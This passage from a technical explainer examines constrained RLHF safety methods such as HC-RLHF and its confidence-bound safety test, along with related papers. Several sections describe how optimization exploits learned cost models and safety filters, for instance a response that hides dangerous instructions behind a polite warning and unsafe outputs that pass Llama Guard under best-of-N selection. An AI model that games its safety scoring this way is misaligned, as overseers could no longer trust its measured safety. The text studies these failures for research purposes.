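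The cost models made many mistakes. They classified 95.6% of responses correctly in the first round but about 85% in the other two. The drop may reflect harder examples, since the data changed from round to round. They ranked pairs of responses correctly about 75% of the time.

### A procedure that can refuse to return a model

Safe RLHF gives no guarantee that the finished model meets the cost limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one with an algorithm called HC-RLHF. The designer chooses a limit τ on the average predicted cost and an accepted chance of failure δ, which is 10% in their experiments. The algorithm then works as follows:

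1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains a candidate to maximize predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. A Lagrange multiplier enforces an inflated constraint, which requires the mean cost plus K standard deviations to be at most τ.
3. The candidate answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. A t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the average cost, U = mean + t × s/√m. Here m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t is about 1.28 for a δ of 10%.
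5. If U is at most τ, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

(The algorithm as printed compares the bound with zero but never subtracts τ from the costs. The theorem needs that subtraction whenever the limit is not zero.)

Without the inflated constraint, a candidate would end up close to the limit and often fail the test. Chittepu and colleagues also intend the inflation to offset the optimizer's curse. They set K to 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the number of responses per update. With 4,000 test prompts and a B of 128 (32 responses on each of four processors), K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, training therefore targets a cost about 5 below the limit, while the test requires a margin of only 0.2.

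The design comes from a general proposal for machine learning. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, described the same sequence of data split, candidate selection, safety test and possible refusal. They require that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns, and g is positive if the result behaves unacceptably. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. One of their examples sets insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary algorithm that penalized low blood sugar often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials.

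### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model, meaning one whose true average predicted cost is above τ. The model passed the test, so U is at most τ and therefore below the true average. A valid confidence bound falls below the true average with probability at most δ. Returning no model never counts as unsafe, so the chance of returning an unsafe model is at most δ.

Because the test prompts play no part in training, the bound is as valid for this candidate as for a model picked in advance, however noisy the training was. The proof requires no safe starting policy, step-size rule or smoothness bound, and a few thousand prompts are enough. ZO-LBPG's theorem requires vastly more data but covers every policy during training, while HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only the model it returns. That is usually acceptable for text generation in a laboratory, where nobody acts on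 the responses during training.

The 10% bounds how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, not the share of returned models that are unsafe. Suppose 100 developers use HC-RLHF, and 90 of them train candidates with costs just over the limit. About 9 of those candidates pass the test. If 8 of the 10 safe candidates also pass, about 9 of the 17 released models are unsafe.

The t-test assumes that the average of the test scores follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on such an approximation, so the label fits HC-RLHF. For 4,000 scores from a cost model, the approximation is probably good. Chittepu and colleagues also show how to replace the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality, which only requires known bounds on the scores. If scores lie between −50 and 50, the margin grows from 0.2 to about 1.7. In the example, the training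 target is already 5 below the limit, so the developer could drop the normality assumption with little loss.

### Thirty trials without a rejection

Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three language models, with a limit of zero and a δ of 10%. Each run used 1,000 examples resampled from their data. They tested the resulting models on a large held-out set and found none unsafe.

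Zero failures in 30 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. That only just supports the 10% tolerance, and the evidence here is weaker because the resampled datasets overlap. A bigger problem is that every candidate passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it. The experiment is evidence that the inflated constraint produced safe candidates in this setting. To check the test itself, researchers could give it candidates with an average cost slightly over the limit and count how many pass.

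A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. It had one trial at each of five limits:

| Limit | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

This is roughly what one would expect from the two constraints alone. When the limit is strict enough to matter, Safe RLHF is trained to meet the limit itself and can easily exceed it, while HC-RLHF is trained to meet a lower one. Safe RLHF might have done equally well with its limit lowered by the same margin. One trial per limit is also too few to establish a failure rate for either method.

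In another comparison, which did not use the cost model, GPT-4o-mini judged the two Llama models' responses to 100 test prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This is modest evidence that the improvement is not limited to the cost model's scores.

### Testing more than one candidate

The 10% tolerance applies to one test of one candidate. A developer who gets "No Solution Found" will probably train and test another. If five unsafe candidates are each tested on fresh prompts, with up to a 10% chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

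The union bound can correct for running several tests. If each of five tests has a failure probability of 2%, their total failure probability is at most 10%. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 10, this raises the margin from 0.20 to only 0.32.

The developer can reuse the same prompts if they learn nothing from each failed test except that the candidate failed, and stop at the first pass. Five tests at 2% each then still keep the total chance of error within 10%, because each new candidate depends on the test data only through the fact that the earlier ones failed. If the developer reads the failed responses and uses them to improve the next candidate, the test prompts become training data and the bound no longer applies.

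### Fresh prompts, same cost model

When the van company drove 30 new shifts with its chosen policy, it got a fair estimate because it measured blocked minutes directly. New prompts do less for a language model. They protect against a candidate that was lucky with its training prompts, but the cost model that guided the training also scores the test. The cost by human judgment is

average true cost = average predicted cost + average error of the cost model

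and the confidence bound covers only the predicted cost. Suppose a candidate puts a polite warning in front of dangerous instructions, and the cost model scores such responses at −10 when raters would put them at 20. If a tenth of all responses are like this, the predicted average is too low by 3. It is still too low by 3 with four million test prompts.

Training tends to increase this error, because the optimizer's curse applies to predicted costs too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of the same effect with a reward model. A language model produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The rare output is the worst of the three but has the highest learned reward. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks reliable on ordinary data. Training multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional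 to e^(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimization. If the rare output's reward is 0.1 higher than the best output's and λ is 0.025, the rare output goes from about 1/25 as likely as the best one to more than twice as likely.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) reports a similar effect with a learned safety filter. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. The researchers discarded the responses that the filter, Llama Guard, rejected and chose the one with the highest learned reward from the rest. They used a separate classifier's labels as the ground truth for safety. With one response per prompt, 9.1% of the accepted responses were unsafe. When they chose from 256 using a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, the share rose to 13.4%. With a different reward model, but the same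 filter and responses, it fell to 6.8%. The share of unsafe responses that get through therefore depends on the reward model as well as on the filter's accuracy.

This can happen even when the average error is low. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher learned reward than any safe response. By Wachi and colleagues' bound, the highest-scoring of 100 responses is unsafe at least 63% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 at least 99% of the time. These results apply to selection among finished responses, not to training, but reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring responses more likely.

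Keeping the new model close to the original limits how much less safe it can become. Wachi and colleagues prove that if a share κ of accepted responses is unsafe under the original model, the share under the new model differs from κ by at most √(χ²κ(1 − κ)), where χ² measures how far the new model has moved from the original. With κ at 1% and χ² at 1, the unsafe share could still reach about 11%.

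More human judgments also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model of training that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is now the permitted divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the bound and may reduce the true reward. With p at 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data part of the bound by 37%. Raising it by another 41% would take about 180 billion comparisons.

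Aouad and colleagues tested how the gains depend on M, using reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model. The square root of log M fitted the gains well, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted responses rather than training a policy. Under the same assumptions, a similar limit should apply to how much true harm a learned cost model can remove.

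HC-RLHF's training also does nothing to make a cost of zero the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone and drop the loss terms that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula would fit the comparisons equally well if every cost rose by 5. A certified average cost below zero therefore does not show that raters would call most responses harmless.

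Thomas and colleagues' framework accepts other measures of undesirable behaviour, so the safety test could use human labels on the held-out responses instead of a learned cost. If raters find no harmful response among 230, a developer can say with 90% confidence that the harmful share is at most 1%. With 4,000 labels, a candidate could have about 31 harmful responses and still pass. This test needs neither the normal approximation nor the cost model, but it depends on the raters' judgment. Thomas and colleagues also note that their framework does not address harms the user never considered.

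### Newer constrained methods and their assumptions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of predicted costs instead of their average. The method, RAD, sorts the new and original models' costs separately from lowest to highest and compares them at each rank. It averages the reductions, counting any increase as zero, and requires the average to be at least 10. The designer can give more weight to the highest costs.

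The constraint does not count ranks where the new model is worse. If costs fall by 12 in the lower nine-tenths of the distribution and rise by 50 in the worst tenth, the unweighted result is 10.8 and the model passes. The guarantee of lower risk therefore holds in full only if there are no such increases. The paper reports that they typically approach zero near the end of training, but the constraint does not ensure this.

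*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged. LARA scores each response as reward − λ × cost and uses the scores to choose among several responses. With a frozen model, the expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find λ without the oscillation that occurs when the policy also changes. The theory assumes fixed, bounded reward and cost models and at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. It applies to sampling that reweights complete responses. For methods that steer the model word by word, the same λ is only a heuristic.

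*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains the cost model on responses labeled harmful or harmless instead of on pairwise comparisons, which have to rank one response as worse even when both are harmless. The resulting model agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. The method also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, which brings back the problem of choosing the penalty's size.

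*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that a bounded true cost exists and that human comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It limits the expected cost because a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with neural networks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses model error more directly by treating the learned reward as uncertain. As with robust CMDPs, this protection depends on whether the uncertainty set contains the truth.

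### When the prompts change

HC-RLHF's theorem assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test set. In the HC-RLHF paper, Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to evade detection. Suppose a model has an average cost of −10 on ordinary prompts and 20 on hostile ones. If 5% of prompts are hostile, the overall average is −8.5, which is within a limit of −7. If the share rises to 15%, the average becomes −5.5, which exceeds the limit. In both cases, a person who sends only hostile prompts gets responses with an average cost of 20.

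The RAD experiments tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the responses. Safe RLHF's response was less harmful than that of the model without safety training in 68% of comparisons and more harmful in 12%, so much of the benefit carried over to the new prompts. Differences between the safety methods were less clear. The version of RAD that considers only the worst costs beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%, and both figures varied by about 7 percentage points between seeds.

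A developer can prepare for a changing mix of prompts by dividing the test prompts into groups, such as medical questions and hostile requests, and requiring the candidate to pass in every group. If the average cost is within the limit in each group, it is within the limit for any mix of them. The developer doesn't need to lower δ, because a model that is unsafe in one group can be released only if it passes the test in that group. But this protects only against changes in the groups' proportions, not against a new kind of attack, which would belong to none of them.

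HC-RLHF guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it will not return a model whose average predicted cost exceeds the limit on prompts like those in the test. The guarantee relies on approximate normality and a single test on held-out prompts. It does not cover policies during training or harm that the cost model misses.
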